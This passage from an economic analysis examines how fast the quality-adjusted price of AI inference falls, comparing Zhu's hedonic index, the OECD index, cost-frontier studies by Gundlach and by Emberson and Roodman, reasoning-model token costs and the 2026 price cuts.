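The step in early 2025 is harder to express this way because it is the first movement in the series and has no earlier trend to compare it with. A version of the index with seven-month windows starts in July 2024. It fell by 1.03 over the 25 months to August 2026, while the 13-month version fell by 1.15 over the last 19 of those months. If the seven-month version also fell by 1.15 over those 19 months, quality-adjusted prices must have risen slightly in the second half of 2024, which would make the step stand out more. But the shorter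 windows may just measure the later months differently.

A 2025 column in Herald Business by one of the researchers behind the OECD's price index described R1 as close to OpenAI's o1 in performance and more than 25 times cheaper. But one model has little effect on an average. The regressions use about 200 prices a month, so a new model priced at 1/25 of the norm for its capability would lower the average log price by ln 25 ÷ 200, or 0.016. Even in a month with only 50 prices, the effect would be 0.064. Several hosts may have listed R1, which would multiply its effect, but a step of this size probably required a group of new models.

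The monthly figures are also very imprecise. A typical movement in the first version has a standard error of about 0.05, more than the average month's fall. For February 2025 the estimate was a fall of 0.145 with a standard error of 0.134, so the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of 0.41 to a rise of 0.12. With the typical error, the interval for the largest fall, 0.23, would run from 0.13 to 0.33, clearly above the average month's fall, but with an error as large as February's it would include zero. The 0.23 is also likely to be an overestimate, because the largest of eighteen noisy estimates is likely to be one that error has inflated.

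Even if the largest monthly fall was exactly 0.23, it is too small to count as a jump on this evidence. Farmer and Lafond's link between speed and volatility gives a yearly volatility of 0.02 + 0.76 × 0.51 = 0.41, or 0.12 a month if monthly shocks are independent. A fall of 0.23 is then 1.6 standard deviations larger than the average monthly fall, and about two in three 18-month periods would contain at least one fall that large.

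### No fall from January to July 2026

If the index did not fall after January 2026, the entire decline of 0.77 happened in the twelve months before, when quality-adjusted prices more than halved. A change in the rate of decline from 0.77 a year to zero would be a severe trend break.

Six months are too few to establish a slowdown. With an average fall of 0.043 a month and a volatility of 0.12, about one six-month period in five would show no decline by chance alone. By the rough rule used earlier for productivity, 4σ²/δ², a slowdown this large would take about 14 months to distinguish from noise. Providers also cut prices again after July.

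Part of the change may come from the falling capability premium. The index values each gain in quality at the premium buyers currently pay, so with a premium of 0.45 instead of 0.79, the same improvement in models lowers the index by little more than half as much. The index could therefore have fallen more slowly even if developers kept improving their models at the old pace.

### The false fall of August 2026

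Zhu's first version ran one month longer, to August 2026, and reported a log rate of 0.73 a year. Multiplying each version's rate by the length of its period and subtracting one result from the other gives the extra month's contribution.

| Period | Months | Log rate per year | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 to August 2026 | 19 | 0.728 | 1.15 |
| January 2025 to July 2026 | 18 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
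| August 2026 alone | 1 | – | 0.39 |

A change in the source of the data produced an apparent fall of 32 per cent in one month (a log change of 0.39), and Zhu withdrew the earlier headline figure. The fall was considerably larger than in any genuine month of the series and would have put the index eight months ahead of trend.

Zhu took past prices largely from archived web pages and the newest ones from current pages. These sources can give very different prices for the same model, because resellers set their own prices and some lists still show models that providers have retired. Zhu examined the twenty largest gaps between sources, and their median was 48 per cent.

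None of the many checks in the first version caught the problem. Zhu compared forty prices by hand with their source pages, and all were correct. But all forty came from the newest month and the current pages, so they could not show whether August was comparable with July. Zhu also varied the blend of input and output prices, the length of the windows and the treatment of providers, but every variant ended in August and so had the same flaw.

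One variant, with 25-month windows, contained a clue. Its index covers only January to August 2026 and fell by 0.38 in that time, almost exactly the size of the false fall, as expected if prices were flat until July. But as a yearly rate this was 0.65, which looked normal beside the headline figure of 0.73. A chart of the monthly changes would have shown the false fall much more clearly.

The matched-model index hardly moved in August. Its rates in the two versions, 0.097 over 19 months and 0.07 over 18, imply a fall of only about 0.05 that month, so nearly all of the apparent drop came from a change in which models were in the sample. A real wave of cheap new models would produce the same pattern, and the steps of 2025 showed it too. To tell whether there was such a wave in August, an analyst has to check whether the models that first appear in the data that month went on sale then.

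Standard errors do not detect this kind of mistake, because they measure the scatter among prices and assume that the prices are comparable. The corrected rate of 0.51 lies inside the interval one would infer from the first version, but that interval also contains many wrong rates. The correction barely changed one of Zhu's main claims. The first version found that matched-model methods miss 87 per cent of the decline, and the new rates of 0.51 and 0.07 imply about 86 per cent.

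### When models have seen the test

If a model was trained on a benchmark's questions, its score overstates its ability. This contamination makes the model look cheaper for its ability than it is, so adding the model to a quality-adjusted price index lowers the index even if buyers gain nothing.

The natural test for contamination is to compare models released before a benchmark was published, which cannot have been trained on it, with models released afterwards. Zhu could not do this for seven of the ten linking benchmarks because they are older than nearly every model in the data. Instead, Zhu checked whether models from different years scored differently from what their overall capability would predict, after allowing for scores bunching up near 100 per cent. Nine of the ten benchmarks had enough data for this check, and six failed it: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, the mathematics test GSM8K, and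 three older tests of common sense and school science.

Failing this check does not prove contamination, because models from different years differ in many ways and developers may have improved these skills faster than others. But the list includes GPQA Diamond, which sets the units of Zhu's scale and supplied much of Epoch AI's evidence for sudden price falls in 2024.

Zhu then repeated the estimates without the six. The ranking of models barely changed (the correlation between the old and new orders was 0.998), but the index fell much more slowly. In the first version, its annual rate of decline dropped by 0.49, from 0.73 to about 0.24. Both figures include August, so the exact size of the effect is doubtful, but the revised index also falls more slowly without the six.

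This can happen because the index depends on the distances between models as well as their order. In the invented example below, three models are on sale in month 1 and three better ones replace them in month 2 at the same list prices. The premium is 0.5 throughout.

| | All benchmarks | Without the suspect ones |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities in month 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Capabilities in month 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 2.2, 3.2, 4.2 |
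| Rise in average capability | 3 | 2.2 |
| Change in the index | −1.5 | −1.1 |

The six models keep the same order, but the fall in the index shrinks by more than a quarter. Stretching the whole scale evenly would not change the index, since doubling every capability score would halve the premium per point. The index changes when the gaps between generations change relative to the gaps within a generation, because the regression estimates the premium from models on sale in the same month and then applies it to the improvement from month to month.

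Old benchmarks supply much of the measured distance between older and newer models. If newer models had seen the questions, that distance was too large and the index fell too fast, so the slower rate may be closer to the truth. But the six benchmarks also provide 1,026 of the 4,605 scores, and many of the older models have few others, so leaving these benchmarks out also removes good evidence. Developers and leaderboards usually defend benchmarks by showing that rankings stay stable, but a price index also depends on the distances between models, which can be wrong even when the rankings are right.

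### The OECD's index

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes a second quality-adjusted price index. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) reported an average price fall of 80 per cent in two years, a log rate of 0.80 a year. An update in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) gives a fall of nearly 80 per cent for language models between January 2024 and April 2026, a log rate of about 0.7 a year.

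Both rates are higher than Zhu's 0.51, but the periods differ. If the OECD's index had followed Zhu's from January 2025, it would have fallen by 0.77 by April 2026. The remaining 0.84 would have occurred in 2024, a fall of 57 per cent in the year of the Chinese price war. That is plausible, so the two indices need not conflict. However, totals for whole periods cannot confirm the two steps of 2025.

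The OECD researchers also track an "economic frontier", the models that offer the best performance for their price. On average, competitors replaced 30 per cent of these models every month, so a model typically stayed on the frontier for a little over three months. This turnover suggests that new models lowered prices almost continuously, although it does not measure how much cheaper each new model was.

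In the same research, the size of the price decline depends on what is measured. According to the Herald Business column, the price of GPT-4's level of performance fell more than 100-fold between March 2023 and February 2025. The index fell about fivefold in two years. Both figures can be right, because only the first is measured entirely from GPT-4's high launch price.

One adjustment behind the index is open to doubt. Customers pay for the hidden tokens that reasoning models generate, so if a model writes 4,000 hidden tokens for 1,000 visible ones, each visible token costs five times the list price. The OECD's *AIKoD data*, a note on the underlying database, describes an adjustment for this that multiplies the output price by visible tokens divided by total tokens, which is one fifth in this example. Applied as written, the formula would make reasoning models look cheaper than they are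 and exaggerate the fall in prices after they arrived in late 2024. The researchers probably used the inverse, in which case the published formula is wrong.

The OECD's index is not an independent check on Zhu's either, because both rely on data from Artificial Analysis. The database note also lists MMLU and GPQA among the OECD's measures of quality. Both tests are among the six that Zhu suspects are contaminated, so contamination could make both indices fall too fast.

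## The cost of completing a task

Zhu and the OECD tracked the price of tokens, but a buyer's bill also depends on how many tokens each task takes. That number rose sharply when OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that when Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's o1 on seven benchmarks, the model produced over 44 million tokens, about eight times as many as GPT-4o, and the tests cost $2,767.

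*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that hidden reasoning made up a median of 94.7 per cent of the cost of the reasoning runs it examined. If a model produced half as much hidden reasoning in a run with that share, the run would cost about 47 per cent less, but an index of token prices would not change.

Studies that measure the cost of a whole task mostly find that the cost of reaching a given score falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 13 each year, although Zhu's per-task index shows no reliable fall. None establishes a sudden break in costs.

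### When the cheaper token costs more

*OckBench* (2025) is a benchmark that counts both a model's correct answers and the tokens it uses. On it, a small model from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family averaged 116,200 tokens, while a large one with over forty times as many parameters averaged 26,200. The token prices in this table are invented, but the other inputs are measured.

| | Small model | Large model |
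|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $0.20 | $2.00 |
| Tokens per attempt | 116,200 | 26,200 |
| Cost per attempt | 2.3 cents | 5.2 cents |
| Share of problems solved | 21.5% | 67.5% |
| Cost per correct answer | 10.8 cents | 7.8 cents |

The small model's tokens cost a tenth as much as the large model's, but each correct answer costs about 40 per cent more. Its tokens would have to cost a fourteenth as much for the two models to cost the same per correct answer. This calculation favours the small model, because it assumes that every attempt has an independent chance of success, and there are probably problems the small model would never solve.

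Buyers can also change how many tokens a model uses by adjusting its effort setting. In *The Reasoning Tax*, moving GPT-5.5 from high to extra-high effort on GPQA Diamond raised hidden reasoning from 76.7 to 85.5 per cent of the bill. If the rest of the bill stayed the same size, the total rose by about 60 per cent. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Sonnet 5 defaults to high effort. A provider that changed such a default would immediately change its customers' bills without changing its list prices.

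Token use can fall as well. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath comparison, GPT-5.2 at low effort matched the score that o4-mini had reached at high effort eight months earlier. Token use fell 8.6-fold but the cost fell only about threefold, so each of GPT-5.2's tokens must have cost nearly three times as much as one of o4-mini's. A chart of token prices would show a steep rise over those eight months, even though the cost of reaching that score fell at a rate of about fivefold a year.

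### Pricing a whole benchmark

Gundlach and colleagues made this kind of comparison for many models at once. They took the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's benchmark runs and multiplied it by the lowest price that any provider charged for that model, using archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × (log-odds of the score) + β₂t + error

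The cost is for running the whole benchmark once, and t is time in years. Including the score holds quality constant, so the cost of reaching a given score falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. A model enters the data again whenever its price changes, so GPQA Diamond has 138 prices for 93 models. SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, has only 21 prices for 19 models.

The main results leave out every model that an earlier model beat on both score and cost. The table compares the main results with the results for all models. AIME here is a set of practice problems for an American school mathematics contest.

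| Times cheaper each year | Best-value models | 90% interval | All models | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 | 2.1 to 6.8 |
| AIME | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 | 3.7 to 13.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 to 6.9 |

A factor below 1 means that costs rose. For software repair, the interval runs from a rise of almost 50 per cent a year to a 32-fold fall, so it is unclear from the 13 prices behind it whether costs fell.

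The estimated fall in cost depends heavily on which models are included. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that costs fell more slowly across all models because many developers were pursuing other goals, such as speed. The filter probably contributes too, since it removes late models that are expensive for their score and keeps those that are cheap. Among open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, costs fell by an estimated factor of 4.6 a year with the filter and 1.2 without it, and the interval for the second estimate (0.6 to 2.4) includes 1, which would mean no fall. A buyer who always switched to the best offer got the larger saving, but it was not typical of the models on sale.

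Even the filtered rates are far below most of the 9-fold to 900-fold falls in Epoch AI's earlier study of token prices. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap partly to their larger sample, which is convincing because one cheap model such as Phi 4 can no longer set the final price in almost half the series. They also attribute it to counting tokens, but that effect is less certain. Counting tokens lowers the measured rate when newer models generate more tokens than older ones, and in the FrontierMath comparison the newer model generated far fewer.

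Gundlach and colleagues also fitted one line through models of all ability levels, whereas Epoch AI fitted a separate line for each score. For some scores, Epoch AI extrapolated a yearly rate from a few months of rapid decline.

A single slope cannot show a jump or a trend break, however, and the paper's charts suggest that the decline was uneven. On AIME, models costing 10 cents matched the performance that models costing a dollar had reached about three months earlier. At that pace, costs would fall ten-thousandfold in a year, whereas the fitted rate is about twelvefold.

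### The best model gets more expensive

The cost of reaching any given score fell, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the highest-scoring model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Both can happen at once. If the price per token falls to a tenth but the next small gain in accuracy takes a hundred times as many tokens, the new record score costs ten times more.

The range is wide partly because few models set records. The paper's samples contain only seven that did on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other two benchmarks. Some individual costs were very high, though. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

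Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how fast scores would have risen at a fixed cost, to see how much of the progress came from higher spending. On GPQA Diamond, the log-odds of the best-value models' scores rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 a year with cost held constant. At those rates, a score of 50 per cent would rise to 79 per cent after a year, or to 66 per cent with cost held constant. On AIME and SWE-bench Verified, holding cost constant slowed progress by less than a fifth.

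### The price of thought

Emberson and Roodman covered a longer period in *The plunging price of thought*. For five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess, they calculated the cheapest way to reach each score at each date since 2023.

Their method, as Zhu describes it, searches across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. A token budget limits how much reasoning a model can write out before it answers, so one model can have several combinations of score and cost. Suppose a model scores 80 per cent for 10 cents a question at full effort and 75 per cent for 1 cent at low effort. A study that tested it only at full effort would overestimate the cost of scoring 75 per cent by a factor of ten.

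Some models never reach such a frontier. Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) found that, for every effort setting of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, some setting of its sister models Sol or Luna performed better at the same cost or equally well at a lower cost.

The cost of reaching a given score fell by an average of 47 per cent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. It fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics.

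The decline slows over time, which these averages do not show. Roodman and Bye report that the cost of reaching a given score falls by 66 per cent a quarter when models first reach it, but by only 32 per cent a quarter two years later. In log terms, the later rate is little more than a third of the initial one, though they describe it as half as fast. The table is based on the assumption that the log rate declines evenly between the two figures.

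| Time since a model first reached the score | Log rate per year | Annual factor | Total fall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 | 75 | – |
| 1 year | 2.9 | 19 | 37-fold |
| 2 years | 1.5 | 4.7 | 350-fold |

Extending the initial rate for two years would give a 5,600-fold fall, which is 16 times too large. Roodman and Bye suggest that the early fall is steep because companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. The large, expensive models that start most fixed-score series probably make it steeper.

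The pattern may also explain the acceleration that Epoch AI's earlier study seemed to find in 2024. The curves that started that year were all less than a year old when the study ended, and new curves fall fastest. Adding new curves can therefore make the overall decline appear to speed up, even if the cost of reaching each score still falls in the same way as before.

Emberson and Roodman's results show no sign of a lasting change in the overall rate. Roodman and Bye say that coarser evidence suggests the same rate back to November 2021. Only a large change would show up in such evidence. The averages also reveal little about jumps, because averaging over many scores and benchmarks smooths out the steps in any one curve.

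In the report's best-known example, the cost fell much faster than average. Scoring 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond cost 30 cents a question with o3. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna, a 725-fold fall. Based on the pattern in the table, the cost of reaching a typical score would have fallen about 140-fold in 18 months.

The example's starting date is also doubtful. Roodman and Bye date o3 to 31 January 2025, but Epoch AI's capability table dates it to 16 April. Roodman and Bye may have meant o3-mini, which OpenAI released at the end of January. The cost fell roughly 90-fold a year if counted from January, or roughly 190-fold a year if counted from April.

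### Against sequencing, batteries and electricity

Roodman and Bye also compared the fall with those of four earlier technologies. They say AI has become cheaper four times as fast as DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as lithium batteries. These multiples must be ratios of log rates, because dividing AI's factor of 13 by 18 gives a factor below 1, which would mean that batteries were getting more expensive. Dividing AI's log rate of about 2.56 by each multiple gives the implied log rate for each earlier technology.

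| Technology | AI's rate as a multiple | Implied log rate | Implied fall in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 4 | 0.64 | 47% |
| Computing | 6 | 0.43 | 35% |
| Lithium batteries | 18 | 0.14 | 13% |
| Electricity, century to 1973 | 54 | 0.05 | 5% |

The figure for computing is close to the rates Nordhaus found for the decades after the Second World War. The cost of reaching a new score falls rapidly at first, but that alone doesn't explain why AI costs fall so much faster than computing costs. Two years after a model first reaches a score, the cost of reaching it is still falling more than three times as fast as the cost of computing.

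The comparison with electricity is weaker because a kilowatt-hour does the same work whoever sells it, while a cheap model can match an older one's test score and still be worse at other tasks. Lehr, a commenter on the article, added that investors have let AI companies run large losses, so they may be subsidizing part of the fall in prices.

Another commenter argued that the price of finished work includes retries, checking and a person's approval, and must therefore fall more slowly. Suppose a person's check costs $1 per answer. If the model's cost falls 725-fold, from 30 cents to almost nothing, the total falls by 23 per cent, from $1.30 to $1.00. Cheaper models could eventually do some of the checking, but until they do, large falls in inference costs hardly change the cost of such work.

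### Why Zhu found no fall

Zhu also built an index of cost per task by multiplying each model's list price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. Zhu then used the same hedonic regression to estimate the change in cost at constant capability. In this table, a minus sign means a fall.

| Method | Period | Yearly change in log cost | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regression for all months | April 2025 to July 2026 | +0.31 | −0.61 to +1.45 |
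| 7-month windows | September 2025 to July 2026 | +0.79 | −0.16 to +1.75 |
| 13-month windows | March to July 2026 | −0.48 | −1.45 to +0.62 |

The three estimates differ in the direction of change, and every interval includes zero. Zhu withdrew the per-task result reported in the paper's first version and concluded that the data do not establish a decline.

A 13-fold annual fall is a change of −2.56, which lies outside all three intervals. Wide margins of error alone therefore cannot explain why Zhu's result differs from Emberson and Roodman's.

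As with token prices, the main difference is that Zhu averaged over the models on sale, while Emberson and Roodman tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score. Suppose 19 equally capable models each do a task for $1, and a new one does it for 5 cents. The lowest cost falls 20-fold, but the average log cost falls by only ln 20 ÷ 20 = 0.15, a 14 per cent fall in the geometric mean. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) also notes that Emberson and Roodman's analysis does not measure average prices.

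Zhu's data also cover few of the models on the cost frontier. From April 2025 to July 2026, 87 models appeared on Emberson and Roodman's frontier, and Zhu had per-task prices for 14 of them. When each model is counted once for every month it spent on the frontier, Zhu's data cover 54 of 578 entries, or 9 per cent.

Artificial Analysis measured the token counts once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu applied each count to all of that model's earlier months. About two thirds of the observations therefore combine an old price with a newer token count. If a model used fewer tokens after an update, the index would not show the saving. The intervals reflect only the scatter among the prices and the uncertainty in the capability estimates, so they do not account for this error.

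Both results can therefore be right. A buyer who always switched to the best offer could have saved a lot while the typical model on sale became no cheaper to use relative to its ability. A per-task index with token counts from every month would be a much better test of whether the typical cost stayed flat.

### Were reasoning models a break?

Reasoning models produced a clear trend break in Epoch AI's capability index, which had been rising by 6 points a year for models without reasoning. o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and o3 scored 147.1 the following April. That gain took seven months and would have taken 21 at the older pace.

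The same event does not necessarily cause a break in a series that tracks the cost of reaching a fixed score. This invented example shows the cost per question on one test.

| | August 2024 | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to score 50% | 1 cent | 1 cent | 0.1 cents |
| Cheapest way to score 75% | none | 30 cents | 1 cent |
| Best score at any price | 50% | 75% | 85% |
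| Best score for 1 cent | 50% | 50% | 75% |

Reasoning models arrive between the first two dates. The best available score rises sharply, but the cost of scoring 50 per cent does not change. No earlier model scored 75 per cent, so the cost curve for that score starts at 30 cents and then falls quickly, as new curves usually do. People with only a cent to spend see no improvement until a year later.

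An analyst can look for the break by fixing the budget instead of the score, as in the last row. Gundlach and colleagues did this with several budgets, and the results varied by subject. On GPQA Diamond, cheap models improved much more slowly than the best ones, so a good part of the improvement came from spending more per question. On AIME and SWE-bench Verified, which test mathematics and programming, scores rose about as fast under small budgets as under large ones, so much of the gain soon became affordable. Neither result isolates the effect of reasoning from other improvements made at the time.

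Token prices seem to show a more dramatic break. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that reasoning models went from costing 83 times as much per token as other models to about half as much within two quarters, which Du attributes to competition from DeepSeek's R1. Each ratio appears to compare a single reasoning model with the average for non-reasoning models. OpenAI's price of $15 is 83 times the 18-cent average in the third quarter of 2024, and R1's 55 cents is 0.51 times the $1.07 average two quarters later. Part of the change came from the sixfold rise in that average, which was largely due to the mix of models. The rest is the price gap between an expensive reasoning model and a cheap one, and nobody has shown that the price of reasoning in general fell that far. The ratios also leave out the extra tokens that reasoning models write.

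### Will the higher costs last?

The philosopher Toby Ord argued that the shift to reasoning models would impose a lasting cost. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and Ord thinks this training helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. A company can spread the one-time cost of training over all its users, but longer outputs raise the cost of every query.

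Ord also thought that reinforcement learning gives poor returns. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times more inference raised the AIME score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while 100 times more training raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent. The gain from training is roughly half as large, so matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 10,000 (100 × 100) times more training.

In a reply for Epoch AI, Denain accepted that the costs are real but doubted that they would last. Developers can train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, and newer models often need less reasoning to reach the same answer. Denain estimated that the cost of a given ability falls very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year. A job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $2,000 two years later at the slower rate, or $500 at the faster one.

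Denain also considered the 10,000-fold figure weak. It depends on slopes read from a few points on charts without numbers on the horizontal axis, and better training methods may already have improved the returns.

The rising cost of the best model partly supports Ord. A law firm that needs only what a 2025 model could do will soon pay very little, but a laboratory that always needs the newest abilities may face a larger bill each year. Denain conceded that costs could fall more slowly even for older abilities, because models below a certain size may be unable to do complex work however well they are trained. Small models trained by imitation also tend to be more brittle and to do unusually well on benchmarks, so costs may be falling more slowly for real work than measurements indicate.

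## The price cuts of 2026 and the cost of supplying tokens

OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices several times in the summer and autumn of 2026, and by September American firms were paying 41 per cent less per token than in March. GPU rental prices rose over the same year. One of the cuts lowered the price of an existing model by 80 per cent overnight, a drop that technical progress usually takes about a year to produce. OpenAI credited better engineering, but the savings it quantified explain less than a quarter of that cut.

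### Price cuts and cheaper new models

This table gives standard list prices per million input and output tokens. The dates of most of the changes come from Woolf (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Earlier price | New price | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna (small) | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 | Same model, lower price |
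| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra (mid-tier) | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 | Same model, lower price |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol (large) | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 | Same model, temporary offer |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $4 / $20 | $2 / $10 | New model |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.10 / $0.50 | New model |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 | New model |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | $2 / $12 | $1 / $5 | New model |

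OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) confirms both price cuts of 30 July. Luna's new prices are exactly a fifth of the launch prices that Willison (2026) quoted from OpenAI in June.

Unlike the July cut, the October "halving" came from the launch of a new model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* confirms that the new model's prices are 50 per cent lower than those of GPT-5.6 Terra, whose own prices did not fall. The new model also scored 15 percentage points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks, at about a third of the cost. A matched-model index would therefore record all of the July cut but none of the October one.

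Price cuts to existing models used to be rare. Gundlach and colleagues found only one closed model (one whose parameters the developer keeps private) whose token prices changed between April 2024 and November 2025. 第一财经's *OpenAI，新模型价格砍半* (2026) mentions an earlier cut of up to 80 per cent in the output price of OpenAI's o3.

Luna's fivefold price cut is a log change of 1.61. Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of a fixed score fell by an average of 47 per cent a quarter, and at that pace a fivefold drop takes about seven and a half months. But a fixed-score series would probably show a smaller drop. According to Woolf, OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost implies that Luna at its old price would have been worse value than DeepSeek's V4 Pro, so buyers who wanted Luna's level of quality already had a cheaper option.

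### What the token indices measure

Ramp's index is an effective price based on what American businesses spend on OpenAI and Anthropic. Roytburg reported that it fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March to 68 cents in early September. Six weeks later, Phillips reported that it was 48 per cent below a late-February peak of $1.22. The date and value of the peak differ between the two reports, so Ramp had probably revised the series or averaged it differently.

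A second index, from the data company Silicon Data, weights token prices across the market by volume. It fell 54 per cent, from $2.07 in late May to under a dollar in October. The declines in the two indices begin three months apart, so any break is hard to date. Both declines are also measured from the peak of their series, which makes them look as large as possible.

Neither index holds quality or the type of token constant, so both can fall even when no provider has changed a price. The next example uses the list prices of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with invented shares of each type of token.

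| | Price per million | Share in short chats | Share in long agent sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | $0.50 | 80% | 96% |
| Fresh input | $5 | 15% | 3% |
| Output | $25 | 5% | 1% |
| Average price per million | | $2.40 | $0.88 |

The average falls by 63 per cent even though the model and its price list stay the same. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, resends the whole conversation at each step, and most of it comes from the cache. Chris Clark of OpenRouter told Phillips that growing use of agents was lowering token prices in this way.

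Changes to the cached rate therefore affect the average price more than they seem to. On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 at the same input and output prices as Fable 5, but cut the price of cached input from a dollar to 25 cents. With the agent shares in the table, that lowers the average price by 41 per cent. Woolf puts the saving at 70 to 75 per cent, which would require cached tokens to make up nearly all of the bill, not just nearly all of the tokens.

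Switching to cheaper models also lowers the average price. In Ramp's data, the share of usage on frontier models (the most capable ones) fell from about 53 per cent in early August to 45 per cent in September. Even if all other tokens had been free, that shift would have lowered the average price by only 15 per cent (45 ÷ 53 = 0.85). Switching to cheaper models within each group could lower it further.

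Effective prices can fall substantially without a cut in list prices. From 1 August to early September, OpenAI's effective price fell by 38 per cent and Anthropic's by 22 per cent, according to Roytburg. In Woolf's timeline, Anthropic did not lower a standard input or output price in those weeks. It made the introductory price of its Sonnet 5 model permanent, and it introduced a cheaper cached rate only days before Ramp published. Most of Anthropic's 22 per cent fall probably came from changes in what customers bought.

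A move to open-weight models cannot explain much of the decline in Ramp's index, which covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. Such a move can lower Silicon Data's broader index, and that company's head of research named it as one of the causes.

### Rising rents and falling prices

Phillips took the rise in GPU rents and the fall in token prices to mean that AI companies were losing more and more on what they sold. That does not follow, because the cost of a token also depends on how many tokens a GPU produces:

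cost per million tokens = rent per GPU-hour ÷ millions of tokens per GPU-hour

If a GPU rents for $3 an hour and produces 10 million tokens in that time, a million tokens cost 30 cents. If the rent then rises by 20 per cent and output per hour doubles, the cost falls to 18 cents. A provider would need 2.3 times as many tokens from each GPU-hour (1.2 ÷ 0.52) to keep its margin with rents up 20 per cent and token prices down 48 per cent.

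Rents can also rise without chips becoming more expensive to make. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, and such scarcity raises rents on its own. Companies that own their chips or signed long contracts earlier do not pay the current rent.

Because rents rose, cheaper computing time cannot have caused the fall in token prices in 2026. The fall must have come from more output per GPU, smaller models, a different mix of tokens or thinner margins.

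### How tokens become cheaper to produce

Each new generation of chips brings a jump in work done per dollar, but providers replace their chips over years, so their average cost falls more smoothly. But supply can shift quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped 65 per cent more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that the combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled. The average chip shipped was therefore about 21 per cent more powerful than in the previous quarter.

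Batching means serving many requests at once. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, but a single reading can serve the whole batch. Suppose a reading takes 40 milliseconds and each request adds half a millisecond. One request alone takes 40.5 milliseconds per token. A batch of 64 takes 72 milliseconds and yields 64 tokens, or 1.1 milliseconds each, so each token costs 1/36 as much. Doubling the batch to 128 cuts the cost per token by only another 28 per cent, and each customer waits longer for each token.

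Lower numerical precision means storing each parameter in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory a chip has to read and can nearly double its output. The gain from each halving comes all at once, when the provider converts the model, and only a few halvings are possible before the answers get worse.

A mixture-of-experts model is divided into many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, so it needs about an eighteenth of the arithmetic of an ordinary ("dense") model of the same size. The real saving is smaller, because a dense model could probably match its quality with fewer parameters. Gundlach and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models offered the best value among open-weight models at moderate and high scores, while dense models were cheaper at the lowest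 scores. They caution that the mixture-of-experts models were often newer and may have had other advantages.

Training a small model to imitate a large one also lowers the cost.

| Method | How the saving usually arrives | Can it make an existing model cheaper to run? |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | A step per generation, smoothed as providers replace old chips | Yes |
| Batching and better software | Gradually | Yes |
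| Lower precision | In a step of up to twofold | Yes, but answers may change |
| Mixture of experts | In a step, with a new model | No |
| Small model trained on a large one | In a step, with a new model | No |

The two methods that bring the largest sudden savings require a new model, as the last column shows, so they cannot explain the price cut on Luna, an existing model, unless OpenAI replaced the model sold under that name.

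### Chips, algorithms and competition

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the effect of technical progress on prices from the effect of thinner margins. They used the prices of open-weight models as a guide to cost, because competition between hosts should keep the two close. The developer of a closed model can charge whatever customers will pay until a rival catches up.

They divide the yearly fall in the cost of reaching a given score with open-weight models by the yearly fall in the cost of chips, and attribute the rest to algorithms. For chips they used an Epoch AI estimate, which they read as a 30 per cent yearly fall in the cost of a fixed level of performance, a factor of 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43. The table shows this calculation for the best-value models on two benchmarks. Its last row divides the trend for all models by the open-weight trend, which is slightly simpler than their own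 comparison of closed and open-weight models.

| Times cheaper each year | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Open-weight models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| of which chips | 1.4 | 1.4 |
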